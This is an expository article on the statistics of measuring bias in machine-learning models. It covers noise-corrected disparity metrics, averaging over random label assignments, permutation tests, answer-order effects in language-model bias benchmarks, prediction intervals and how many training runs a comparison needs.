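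Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem affects many metrics for comparing several groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest rates, their ratio, and the average distance from the mean. In their simulations, which divided 5,000 people into five to 150 equal groups, the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look more unfair by language than by age simply because the data contain more languages than age brackets. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* notes that standard measures of calibration error, which check whether predicted risks match actual frequencies, also give higher values in smaller groups even when the predictions are equally good.

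The variance between groups is the easiest of these metrics to correct. Write Y_k for the measured rate in group k, μ_k for its true rate, σ_k for its standard error and K for the number of groups. Then, on average,

variance of the Y_k = variance of the μ_k + (1/K) Σ σ_k².

Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance between groups corrects for this noise. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, the uncorrected variance averages 0.0032, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 points, from noise alone. Subtracting 0.16/50 = 0.0032 brings the average back to zero. For two groups, the correction subtracts the squared standard error of the gap from the squared gap, then takes the square root. With a standard error of 5.8 points, a measured gap of 10 points becomes about 8, and a gap of 5 points is set to zero because the subtraction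 gives a negative number.

An ordinary bootstrap inflates the variance estimate again, because the measured rates already contain sampling noise and resampling people from the test set adds about as much more. Lum and colleagues therefore correct each bootstrap estimate for both sources of noise by subtracting the average over groups of 2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n², where Y is now the rate in the resampled group and n is its size. They simulated 1,000 datasets with 100 groups each and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

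| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups had the same true accuracy, every uncorrected interval wrongly indicated a disparity. An auditor could respond by retraining the model with a fairness constraint, needlessly making it less accurate for everyone.

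Lum and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier for the Adult census data, comparing true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both attributes, but the doubly corrected ones included it. The classifier may still be unfair, because the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, which is too few to detect even a fairly large disparity.

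## Averaging over random label assignments

In laboratory studies, researchers often invent the task, and the bias score can depend on an arbitrary choice they made before training. Retraining the network or enlarging its test set doesn't change that choice. In *A systematic study of bias amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) repeatedly made the choice at random and averaged the scores.

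### How the experiment works

Hall and colleagues wanted to control exactly how strongly group membership and label go together in the training data, which is hard to do with photographs of real people. They built artificial tasks from three standard image collections: FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of animals, vehicles and other things. One repetition has four steps:

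1. Draw half of the classes at random and label all their images positive. Label the images in the other classes negative. This is the label assignment.
2. Invert some of the images, so that light areas become dark and dark areas light. Do this to a share ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones, where ε is a number between 0 and ½.
3. Train a residual network, a common design for image classifiers, to predict whether an image is positive or negative.
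4. Compute directional bias amplification from attribute to task (A→T), with inversion as the attribute.

The two groups are the original images and the inverted images, so inversion stands in for gender or race. The network is supposed to learn the classes, but it can also use inversion as a clue, because an inverted image is more likely to be in the negative class.

With ε = 0.1, a set of 1,000 images would look like this:

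| | Original (500) | Inverted (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 300 | 200 |
| Negative | 200 | 300 |

The original images are 60% positive and the inverted ones are 40% positive. This gap of 20 points, or 2ε, is the bias in the data. At ε = 0 both groups have the same share of positives, and at ε = ½ every original image is positive and every inverted one is negative. If a network trained on the 60/40 data predicts "positive" for 65% of the original images and 35% of the inverted ones, its gap is 30 points. Bias amplification is half of the additional 10 points, or 0.05.

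Hall and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 20 times and reported the average with a confidence interval. Read literally, this means each repetition used a new assignment and one new network. They averaged so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary assignment of classes, and they reported confidence intervals because of the Rashomon effect, as Wang and Russakovsky had urged.

### Why the assignment should matter

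There are 252 ways to choose five positive classes out of ten, and about 10^29 ways to choose 50 out of 100. The 252 assignments come in pairs that divide the classes identically but swap the labels, which changes which half of the classes has more inverted images. Researchers could train a network on each of the 252 assignments, but for CIFAR-100 they can only take a sample. Averaging over 20 assignments drawn from 10^29 is nearly as precise as averaging over 20 drawn from 252, because precision depends on how many assignments are drawn and hardly at all on how many exist.

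Some assignments produce much harder tasks than others. In FashionMNIST, one draw might make the T-shirts, shirts, pullovers, coats and dresses positive, and the trousers, bags, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots negative. The network mostly has to tell upper-body clothes from everything else. Another draw might give opposite labels to shirts and T-shirts, and to pullovers and coats. Each pair looks very similar in images 28 pixels wide, so the task is harder.

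Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured how hard it is to tell apart different pairs of CIFAR-100's broader categories. Their network distinguished flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly, but did much worse at distinguishing insects from other invertebrates. Which pairs were hard depended partly on the kind of model, and the distance between two categories' average images explained almost none of the difficulty (R² = 0.058). Researchers therefore can't pick out a typical assignment by inspecting the data, which is a good reason to draw assignments at random.

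The link from difficulty to bias amplification is an inference rather than something these experiments measured across assignments. Suppose the network cannot tell whether a share h of the images is positive or negative, and these ambiguous images are equally common in both groups. The most accurate strategy is to go by inversion, guessing "positive" for the original images and "negative" for the inverted ones. If the network gets all the other images right, its bias amplification is

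h × (½ − ε).

With ε = 0.1, an assignment with 5% ambiguous images would score 0.02, and one with 10% would score 0.04. Real networks don't follow the ideal strategy exactly, but the calculation shows how a harder task can make a network rely more on the group cue even when the bias in the data is the same.

### Twenty assignments or twenty runs

A simple model separates the two reasons for scores to differ. Write B_ij for the bias score of training run j on assignment i. Then

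B_ij = μ + a_i + u_ij,

where μ is the average over all assignments and runs. The assignment effect a_i is the difference between μ and the average score on assignment i, and its standard deviation is σ_a. The run effect u_ij is the remaining difference for one particular network, with standard deviation σ_r. If researchers draw k assignments at random and train r networks on each, the variance of their overall average is

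σ_a²/k + σ_r²/(kr).

The table applies this to a laboratory that can train 20 networks, using invented values of σ_a = 0.02 and σ_r = 0.01.

| Assignments (k) | Runs on each (r) | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.020 |

Twenty runs on one assignment give a very precise average for that assignment, but that average may be far from the average over all assignments. With 20 assignments, increasing from one run to 20 on each would take 400 networks and lower the standard error only from 0.0050 to 0.0045. Using one network on each of 400 different assignments would lower it to 0.0011.

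This holds for any values of σ_a and σ_r. The second term in the formula depends only on the total number of networks, while the first shrinks only if researchers draw more assignments. One run per assignment is therefore the best design for estimating μ on a fixed budget, as long as a new assignment takes no more resources than a new run.

But one run per assignment cannot separate the two sources of variation. The 20 scores would have an expected variance of σ_a² + σ_r² = 0.0005, or a standard deviation of about 0.022. The expected variance would be the same if σ_a were 0.01 and σ_r were 0.02, or if the assignments made no difference and σ_r were about 0.022.

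The Rashomon effect concerns different models for the same task, but two networks trained on different assignments perform different tasks. In the example, differences between assignments make up 80% of the variance in scores. An interval computed from the 20 scores would still be reasonable for μ, but its width would be a poor measure of how much the Rashomon effect contributes to the variance.

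Two runs per assignment would be enough to separate the two sources of variance. Half the average squared difference between paired runs estimates σ_r². Subtracting half of that estimate from the variance of the assignment averages estimates σ_a². For a laboratory with 20 networks, this design would raise the standard error from 0.005 to 0.007.

The model assumes that σ_r is the same for every assignment, but on Jordan's CIFAR-10 tasks, the error rate varied more between runs on tasks where it was higher, so hard assignments may also have noisier bias scores. The model also ignores random variation from the choice of test images. All the assignments partly share this variation because they relabel the same test set.

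### A direct comparison of splits and seeds

Out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a network has learned, has a similar problem. To test a method, researchers usually hide some classes of a dataset during training and check whether the network flags them as unfamiliar. The choice of hidden classes, or split, is arbitrary, so researchers commonly average over three to five random splits. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran an experiment with many runs per split.

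For each of five splits of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Kirchheim and colleagues ran 100 trials with different seeds. The scores differed between splits, but they also varied a lot within a single split. (The seed also determined which images went into the training set, so the variation within a split is not training variance alone.)

They then ran 1,000 simulations for each of five detection methods on several datasets. They repeatedly drew five simulations per method from these and noted which method had the highest average. Three methods each had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset. On one measure for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all five methods won more than 15% of the time, and chance alone would have given each 20%. A published ranking based on five splits could therefore be mostly due to chance.

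Only six comparisons between methods needed five simulations or fewer to show a significant difference, and for some pairs even 1,000 were not enough. Twenty repetitions are better than five, but whether they are enough depends on the size of the difference. Kirchheim and colleagues recommend drawing new simulations until the result is certain enough. However, running an ordinary test after every new simulation and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. Choosing the number of simulations in advance or using a test designed for repeated checking avoids this problem.

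### What the averages showed

Hall and colleagues first varied ε on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100 and found no amplification at ε = 0, when the data contained no bias. Bell and Sagun point out that the definition makes this result unsurprising. The result is only weak evidence that networks treat the groups equally when the data is balanced, since the decision tree that Tokas and colleagues trained on balanced COMPAS data also scored zero despite its 11-point gap.

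The other end of the scale is also fixed. A network that predicts purely by inversion has a gap of 100 points, so bias amplification can never exceed ½ − ε. This limit is zero at ε = ½, because a link that is already perfect cannot get stronger. Any amplification must therefore appear between the two ends, and a comparison of datasets with different amounts of bias partly reflects how much amplification each one allows.

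Hall and colleagues next varied the capacity of the networks. Average amplification followed a v-shape, falling and then rising as capacity grew.

They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small during training. A penalty of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ gave the best accuracy, while 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ gave the least bias amplification. Tuning the penalty for accuracy alone would therefore have produced a network that amplified bias more than necessary. The exact values are less reliable than the finding that they differ, because a little noise can move a curve's lowest point a long way when the curve is nearly flat there.

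To study how bias changes during training, Hall and colleagues trained 50 models for 500 epochs, cutting the size of the weight adjustments to a tenth after epoch 250 and again after epoch 375. Bias amplification varied greatly over that time, so the choice of when to stop training also affects bias. Ganesh and colleagues had traced much of the movement in bias scores within a run to the order of the most recent batches. Averaging over 50 models with different data orders largely cancels this movement, so a trend that remains in the average is better evidence about the training method than a trend in a single run.

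In the last test, Hall and colleagues marked the group with an overlay instead of inversion. For example, the task might be to recognise an airplane with a picture of a bird laid over it. They varied the overlay's strength from 0 to 1, with stronger overlays making the group easier to recognise and the class harder. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. This is the best support for the idea that difficult assignments produce more amplification, because the experiment changed the relative difficulty directly. However, it did so by changing the images, not the choice of positive classes.

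### Later results on the same questions

Bell and Sagun also built tasks from randomly drawn classes, but they used the differences between tasks instead of averaging over them. Each group is a pair of classes. One group might consist of flowers and aquatic mammals, which are easy to tell apart, and the other of medium-sized mammals and carnivores, which are hard to tell apart. The network must classify one class from each pair as positive and the other as negative. Both groups are the same size and have the same share of positives, so group membership does not help predict the label.

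For each task, they measured an estimated accuracy gap using networks trained on each group separately, and an observed gap using networks trained on both together. They drew 30 tasks, plotted the observed gap against the estimated gap, and fitted a line. A slope above 1 means that training on both groups makes the gap between them larger than expected from their difficulty alone. The slope was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network.

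The line shows how the observed gap changes as the difference in difficulty grows, and the distance of the points from the line shows how much individual tasks depart from that trend. This is more informative than an average over 30 randomly drawn tasks, which would have given one number for a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

Some of Bell and Sagun's results differ from those of Hall and colleagues. Making ResNet-18 wider reduced the slope to almost 1, without a v-shape. Bell and Sagun were surprised that weight decay had almost no effect. The slope rose to about 1.2 early in training, then settled slightly above 1. These differences don't show that either study is wrong, because Hall and colleagues measured how much a network exaggerates a link between group and label, while Bell and Sagun removed that link and measured accuracy.

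In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) mathematically analysed ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, and a version of it that behaves like a simplified neural network. As Bell and Sagun did in their experiments, they compared the gap from joint training with the gap from separate training. Their formulas imply there may be an ideal penalty or training time for avoiding amplification. This broadly fits Hall and colleagues' weight decay result, although the two papers define amplification differently and the theory does not predict a value such as 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ for an image network.

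### What the average leaves out

An average over label assignments describes a training method across a family of artificial tasks, not any one network, and it may not describe most of the networks. Suppose the average amplification is 0.01, and σ_a and σ_r have the values from the example. Twenty assignments would give a standard error of 0.005, so a researcher could reasonably report that the method amplifies bias. But if the scores are normally distributed, about a third of the networks would have negative scores, meaning that they weakened the link between group and label. A plot of all 20 scores would show this variation, which is hard to see from the average and its standard error alone.

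Averaged curves can mislead in a similar way. If amplification is lowest at a different network size for each assignment, the average curve will have a shallower dip than any individual curve, and the size at its lowest point may be best for very few assignments. It therefore helps to look at some individual curves before basing advice on the v-shape or the best value of weight decay.

Comparisons between settings are more reliable if researchers use the same assignments in each. Suppose they compare two network sizes, with 20 assignments per size and one run per assignment. If they draw new assignments for the second size, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.007. If they reuse the first 20, and the assignment effects are the same at both sizes, those effects cancel and the standard error falls to 0.003.

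The range of tasks is also narrow. Each task has two labels, two groups and an equal number of positive and negative classes. A single visible change to the image marks the group. Hall and colleagues listed tasks with more than two labels and real-world biases as the next step.

The larger limitation is that averaging over assignments makes sense only if the assignment is arbitrary, as it is when sandals are labeled positive or negative. In hiring, "suitable" and "unsuitable" have fixed meanings, so dividing applicants at random would tell an employer nothing about the hiring tool. The bank in the lending example also has only one assignment, so it should keep that assignment fixed and repeat the training.

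Employers have to decide how to define a suitable employee. They might use sales figures, supervisors' ratings or how long people stay in the job, and each definition could produce a different gap between groups. Unlike random divisions of clothing, these definitions are not interchangeable. Averaging over them would hide a decision that somebody should have to defend, so it is better to report the bias score for each definition separately.

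### Shuffling group labels

A permutation test also uses random reassignment, but to check whether a measured gap is larger than chance would produce if the group made no difference. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) take one finished model and its test results, shuffle the group labels among the people, and recompute the gap. They repeat this many times, typically 1,000, and reject the assumption that the model is fair if the real gap exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

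| | Random label assignment | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which classes are positive | Which group each person belongs to |
| New training | Yes, for every assignment | None |
| Result | An average bias score | Evidence against the absence of a gap |

Ordinary permutation tests can give false alarms because they test a stricter claim than most auditors intend. Shuffling assumes that the two groups are alike in every respect, including features and outcomes. Auditors usually want to know only whether one rate, such as the false negative rate, is the same in both groups.

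DiCiccio and colleagues show the difference with a simulation. Each group has 200 people, but 80% of group A have positive outcomes, compared with 20% of group B. The model correctly identifies 90% of the positives in each group, so the false negative rates are equal. A test at the 5% level should wrongly report unequal rates 5% of the time, but the ordinary permutation test did so in 12.16% of the simulations.

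The cause is the unequal number of positives in the two groups. Group A has about 160 and group B about 40, which gives the measured gap a standard error of 5.3 points. After shuffling, each group has about 100 positives, and the standard error falls to 4.2 points. The shuffled gaps therefore vary too little to show how large a gap chance could produce in the real groups. A normal approximation based on the two standard errors predicts a false alarm rate of about 12%, very close to the simulated result.

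DiCiccio and colleagues studentize every gap, real or shuffled, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error. This brought the false alarm rate down to 4.86%, compared with 10.78% for a basic bootstrap without the correction. FairTest, a software toolkit for detecting unfairness, used a permutation test that also lacked the correction. In a simulation where a model's errors were uncorrelated with the protected attribute, that test found a correlation 75% of the time.

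Even a valid permutation test evaluates only one trained model, not the training method, and with a large enough test set it will detect gaps too small to matter in practice.

In Hall and colleagues' design, the condition ε = 0 comes closest to a permutation test, since the researchers then choose which images to invert purely at random. This breaks the link between group and label before training, whereas a permutation test shuffles the groups after training.

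### Random labels for single images

A random label assignment gives all coats the same label and all sandals the same label, so a network can learn the rule from the training images and apply it to new ones. If each image instead had its own random label, there would be no rule to learn, and the network could only memorise the training set.

Suppose researchers labelled the images by coin toss, then inverted them at the usual rates of ½ − ε in one class and ½ + ε in the other. Inversion would be the only useful clue to a new image's label, so the most accurate strategy would be to predict entirely by group. Bias amplification would then reach its maximum of ½ − ε, or 0.4 with ε = 0.1. The score would be high because the network had nothing else to learn, and researchers could learn little from it about how the network handles ordinary tasks.

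### Shuffled answers in tests of language models

Multiple-choice tests of language models also involve an arbitrary assignment, because someone has to decide which answer gets the letter A. Many models pick some letters or positions more often than others, regardless of what the answers mean. Varying this assignment takes much less compute than varying a division of classes, because only the prompt changes, not the model.

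The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a widely used test of this kind. Each item describes a situation with two people from different social groups and asks a question about them, such as who is bad at maths. The model can choose either person or "unknown". *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) presents a Filipino version that randomises the order of the answers for each prompt. If a model favours the first answer, this turns the preference into noise that largely averages out over many prompts. But because each prompt has only one order, the researchers can't tell how much the order affected a particular answer. Using one training run per label assignment has the same limitation.

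Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, presented 360 gender questions from BBQ in all six possible orders of the three answers and asked each model every version ten times, for a total of 21,600 responses per model. Averaging over all six orders leaves no error from the choice of order, and the ten repetitions show how much a model's answers vary when the order stays the same. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the order of the answers alone could change the bias score by a factor of four.

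Another approach is to weaken the effect of the assignment instead of averaging over it. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, replaced the letters with identical labels and asked models to answer with the full text of their choice. A separate program then matched the response to the most similar option. Across several benchmarks and models, this cut the variance in accuracy between answer orders to a third, with only a small loss of accuracy. Averaging over three independent random orders would reduce the variance by the same amount but take three times as many prompts. They measured accuracy, so their result doesn't show that bias scores would become equally stable.

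Averaging can also reveal that a test measured very little. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 language models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey of people's households, work and education. Other researchers had used such surveys to infer which groups a model best represents. All the models showed a substantial bias in how often they chose the answer labelled A. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reversing the two answers to the question about sex could change the apparent population from mostly male to mostly female.

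Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a large sample when there were too many. For models without further training to follow instructions, the averaged answers were almost uniform, whatever the question. The answers of models with such training varied more from question to question. But a uniform average, such as 50% male and 50% female, can result either from a model giving both answers equal probability in every order or from a model always choosing A.

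## What a confidence interval over models shows

A confidence interval, such as those Hall and colleagues reported, is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true average a stated share of the time, usually 95%. If each score comes from a separate training run, the true average is the average score over a vast number of runs. The interval therefore describes the training method, and an individual model may score well outside it.

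### The average and the next model

Suppose a developer trains a classifier n times, changing only the seed, and scores every model on the same test set. Write m for the mean of the scores and s for their standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is

m ± t × s/√n.

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for s being an estimate. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to experiments on programs that learn by trial and error, gives values of 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. As the number of runs grows, t approaches 1.96.

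A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the score of one further model. That score varies around the true average with a variance of about s², and the estimated average has its own error, with a variance of s²/n. Adding the two gives

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

The table uses a bias score with a mean of 0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.020. It shows how far each interval extends on either side of the mean, assuming the mean and standard deviation stay the same as the developer adds runs.

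| | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | ±0.025 | ±0.009 | ±0.004 |
| 95% prediction interval | ±0.061 | ±0.043 | ±0.040 |

Averaging more runs cancels more of the random variation in the individual scores, so the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero. The next model's score is still subject to that variation, however many others the developer has trained, so the prediction interval never gets much narrower than 1.96 × 0.020, or ±0.039.

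A loan applicant gets a decision from one model, not from the average of 20. Suppose a regulator limits the bias score to 0.080. After 20 runs, the confidence interval for the average is 0.041 to 0.059, which is below the limit. The prediction interval for a single further model goes up to 0.093, however, and about 8% of further models would exceed the limit. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore treats compliance as a matter of probability. Until someone tests the model the bank will use, the applicant needs the prediction interval. After that, the model's own score is better evidence, though it is still uncertain because the test covers a limited number of people.

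Even experts confuse uncertainty about an average with variation in individual outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty about an average often overestimated the effect of a treatment, while those who also saw how much individual outcomes varied judged it more accurately. A paper on bias scores could likewise report both an interval for the average score and one for the scores of individual models.

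Authors should also state what their error bars represent. The checklist in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* covers how the error bars were calculated and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. In the example, ±0.009 could be the standard error from five runs or the 95% confidence interval from 20.

### Scores with a long tail

Both formulas can fail if the scores are far from normally distributed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm whose average score over 1,000 runs was about −425. Most runs scored around −450 and some around −250, so the average described hardly any of them. On another task, about 5% of runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs happened to include none of these, and four of the confidence intervals calculated from it missed the true average. At a 5% failure rate, a sample of ten runs will include no failures about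 60% of the time.

A bias score could have the same kind of tail, with a few runs much less fair than the rest. Plotting every score helps reveal the tail if there are enough runs. The guide also recommends tolerance intervals, which contain a chosen share of all possible runs with a chosen level of confidence. These are wider than prediction intervals. If the scores in the example are normally distributed, an interval that contains 95% of models with 95% confidence is ±0.055 after 20 runs.

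### Comparing two methods

Suppose a second training method has a mean bias score of 0.035 over 20 runs, with the same standard deviation of 0.020. Its confidence interval is 0.026 to 0.044, which overlaps with the first method's interval of 0.041 to 0.059. It would be a mistake to conclude that the methods might be equally biased. The interval for the difference is

0.015 ± 2.024 × 0.020 × √(2/20) = 0.015 ± 0.013,

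which excludes zero. Two separate intervals stop overlapping only when the means differ by the sum of their half-widths, here 0.019. That margin is too strict, because it allows for both averages being wrong by the full amount in opposite directions, which rarely happens when the errors are independent.

Wang and Russakovsky judged differences by whether the intervals overlapped, which can miss a difference in their own data. The interval for T→A bias amplification is 0.014 to 0.039 for the original COCO photographs and 0.034 to 0.051 for those with a noisy mask over the person. The difference is 0.016, and if these are t-intervals, its interval is about 0.003 to 0.029, which excludes zero. Calculating an interval for the difference is a better test than checking for overlap, and it still supports their conclusion that the noisy and full masks were indistinguishable.

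A proper test can still give a false alarm. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared a reinforcement learning algorithm with itself, using five seeds on each side, and got a significant difference (p = 0.031). When there is no real difference, a 5% test will do this one time in 20 by design, but the rate can be higher with few runs. When they repeatedly split runs of one algorithm into two groups of five, a bootstrap over the seeds gave a significant difference about 10% of the time. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances, and advise against bootstrapping with fewer than 20 seeds.

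Pairing can make a comparison more precise. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), every version of an algorithm uses the same 50 seeds. The researchers subtract the scores of runs with the same seed, then compute an interval from the 50 differences. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average difference is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n),

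where σ is the standard deviation across runs of either method. With ρ = 0.5, the margin in the 20-run example falls from ±0.013 to ±0.009. With ρ = 0 there is nothing to gain.

Using the same seed does not guarantee that two methods' bias scores will be correlated. If data order drives the scores, as in the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, methods that shuffle the data identically may have correlated scores. But if one method draws an extra random number before the shuffle, the same seed produces a different order. Pairing by label assignment is more dependable because both methods then do the same task.

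### Many groups and many metrics

A fairness study usually makes many comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 intervals would need 99.75% confidence. This is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as women and women under 25 do, because their intervals tend to be wrong together.

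In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) account for the overlap. They bootstrap the test set and calculate how far each group's result moves from its original value. They rescale these movements by group size, because results for tiny groups vary so much that they would otherwise dominate. They then keep only the largest movement from each bootstrap sample and find the value that 95% of these stay below. In large samples, bounds based on that value have a 95% chance of holding for all the groups at once.

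Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS, whose developer had defended it by arguing that a high-risk label meant about the same for every race. They found, with 90% confidence, that the reoffending rate among defendants labelled high-risk was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. They then computed simultaneous intervals for every combination of race, sex and age. The intervals were consistent with parity for several groups of Black defendants, but not all.

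The method for finding groups that a model may harm has a weaker guarantee, because a false warning does less damage than a false assurance. It keeps the expected share of warnings that are false below a set level, here 10%. When used to search for groups with a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

The guarantees are less exact in small samples. In simulations designed for 90% confidence, all the bounds held at once in 81% to 84% of trials with 100 test cases, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. The method audits one finished model, so its bounds don't cover variation from retraining. A developer could in principle resample training runs too and record the largest change across all groups and metrics, but the warning from Colas and colleagues about small numbers of seeds would apply.

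### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the true difference between two methods is d, and researchers train each method n times. The measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get that result in 80% of studies, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. So

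d = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives the general formula

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ²/d²,

where z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% test and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. With those values, n is about 15.7 × σ²/d². If σ is 0.020, detecting a difference of 0.020 takes 16 runs per method, and detecting half that difference takes 63.

Ginjala and colleagues used this kind of calculation to work out a budget for future studies from the variation between their six speech recognisers. Each ratio in the table is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest.

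| Attribute and measure | σ | Runs for d = 0.5 | Runs for d = 1.0 | Threshold for two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 5 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 94 | 24 | 3.38 |

The formula reproduces their figures. For ethnicity, 15.7 × 0.278²/0.5² is 4.9, which rounds up to five runs. For accent, 15.7 × 1.219²/0.5² is 93.3, which rounds up to 94. The small run counts are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known. With five runs per method and a t-test, the chance of detecting the ethnicity difference is about 70%, and reaching 80% takes six runs. A result of one run makes sense only if somebody has already estimated σ from other runs.

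A more common question is how far apart two single runs must be before the difference exceeds ordinary variation, and the last column gives that distance. The difference between two runs of the same method has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is √2 × σ. About 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. Statisticians use the same limit, called repeatability, for two measurements of one subject, and the University of York's *What is the origin of the formula for repeatablity?* gives the derivation. In the example with σ = 0.020, two runs of a single method could differ by as much as 0.055 through ordinary variation alone, which is more than the average bias score.

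The rule limits false alarms but often misses real differences. If two methods truly differ by 2.77σ, the difference between single runs will exceed the threshold only about half the time. The true difference must be nearly 4σ for an 80% chance of detecting it.

All these figures depend on σ, which six runs estimate only very roughly. If the scores are normal, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate. The number of runs needed is proportional to σ², so the five runs for ethnicity could be anywhere from two to 30, and the 94 for accent anywhere from 37 to about 560. Ginjala and colleagues say that their figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and that 94 should be read as more runs than anyone will train.

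Underestimating σ is more harmful than overestimating it, because it leads to studies that are too small. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a comparison needs 17 runs per method, but a chance underestimate of σ from five pilot runs leads to a plan for seven. They advise doing 20 pilot runs, which would narrow the interval for σ to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate, and then training more models than the formula requires.

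### Five seeds in a study of legal documents

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, measured both training variance and sampling variance. They fine-tuned two versions of LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant says a state has violated. One version had an extra training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. They trained both with the same five seeds and compared demographic parity gaps on 1,000 test judgments, for the seven articles with enough positive cases. The groups are documents with and without certain words, such as "Roma" or "refugee" for ethnicity, so they only roughly reflect the applicants' own characteristics.

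For each seed and article, they bootstrapped the change in the gap, using the same resampled documents for both models. They then counted how many of the seven articles had a 95% interval that included zero.

| Seed | 42 | 13 | 7 | 21 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ethnicity | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Seven of the 35 intervals for gender and six of the 35 for ethnicity excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about two of each. One likely reason is that any two separately trained networks differ slightly, and the bootstrap detects this. The changes had no consistent direction or location across seeds, so there is little reason to attribute them to the penalty.

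A study that used only seed 42 could have reached a different conclusion. With that seed, the penalty reduced the ethnicity gap on Article 6, the right to a fair trial, by 5.9 points, with an interval of 1.9 to 9.9. Only one other seed gave an interval for Article 6 that excluded zero. With seed 42, the penalty also raised the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, by 0.014, whereas over five seeds it lowered the score by an average of 0.014.

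The Article 6 result also clearly shows that intervals can overlap even when there is a difference. The interval for the gap was 25.8 to 37.7 points without the penalty and 20.0 to 31.8 with it, yet the paired interval for the change excluded zero. El Kacemi and colleagues used paired intervals for demographic parity, but their evidence that equalized odds did not change is weaker because it relies on overlapping intervals.

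With five seeds, a signed-rank test, which uses the direction and rank of each difference, can't reach significance even if every difference is in the same direction. Five differences have 32 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, and in two of these all the signs match, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. El Kacemi and colleagues therefore reported the direction for each seed instead of relying on p-values.

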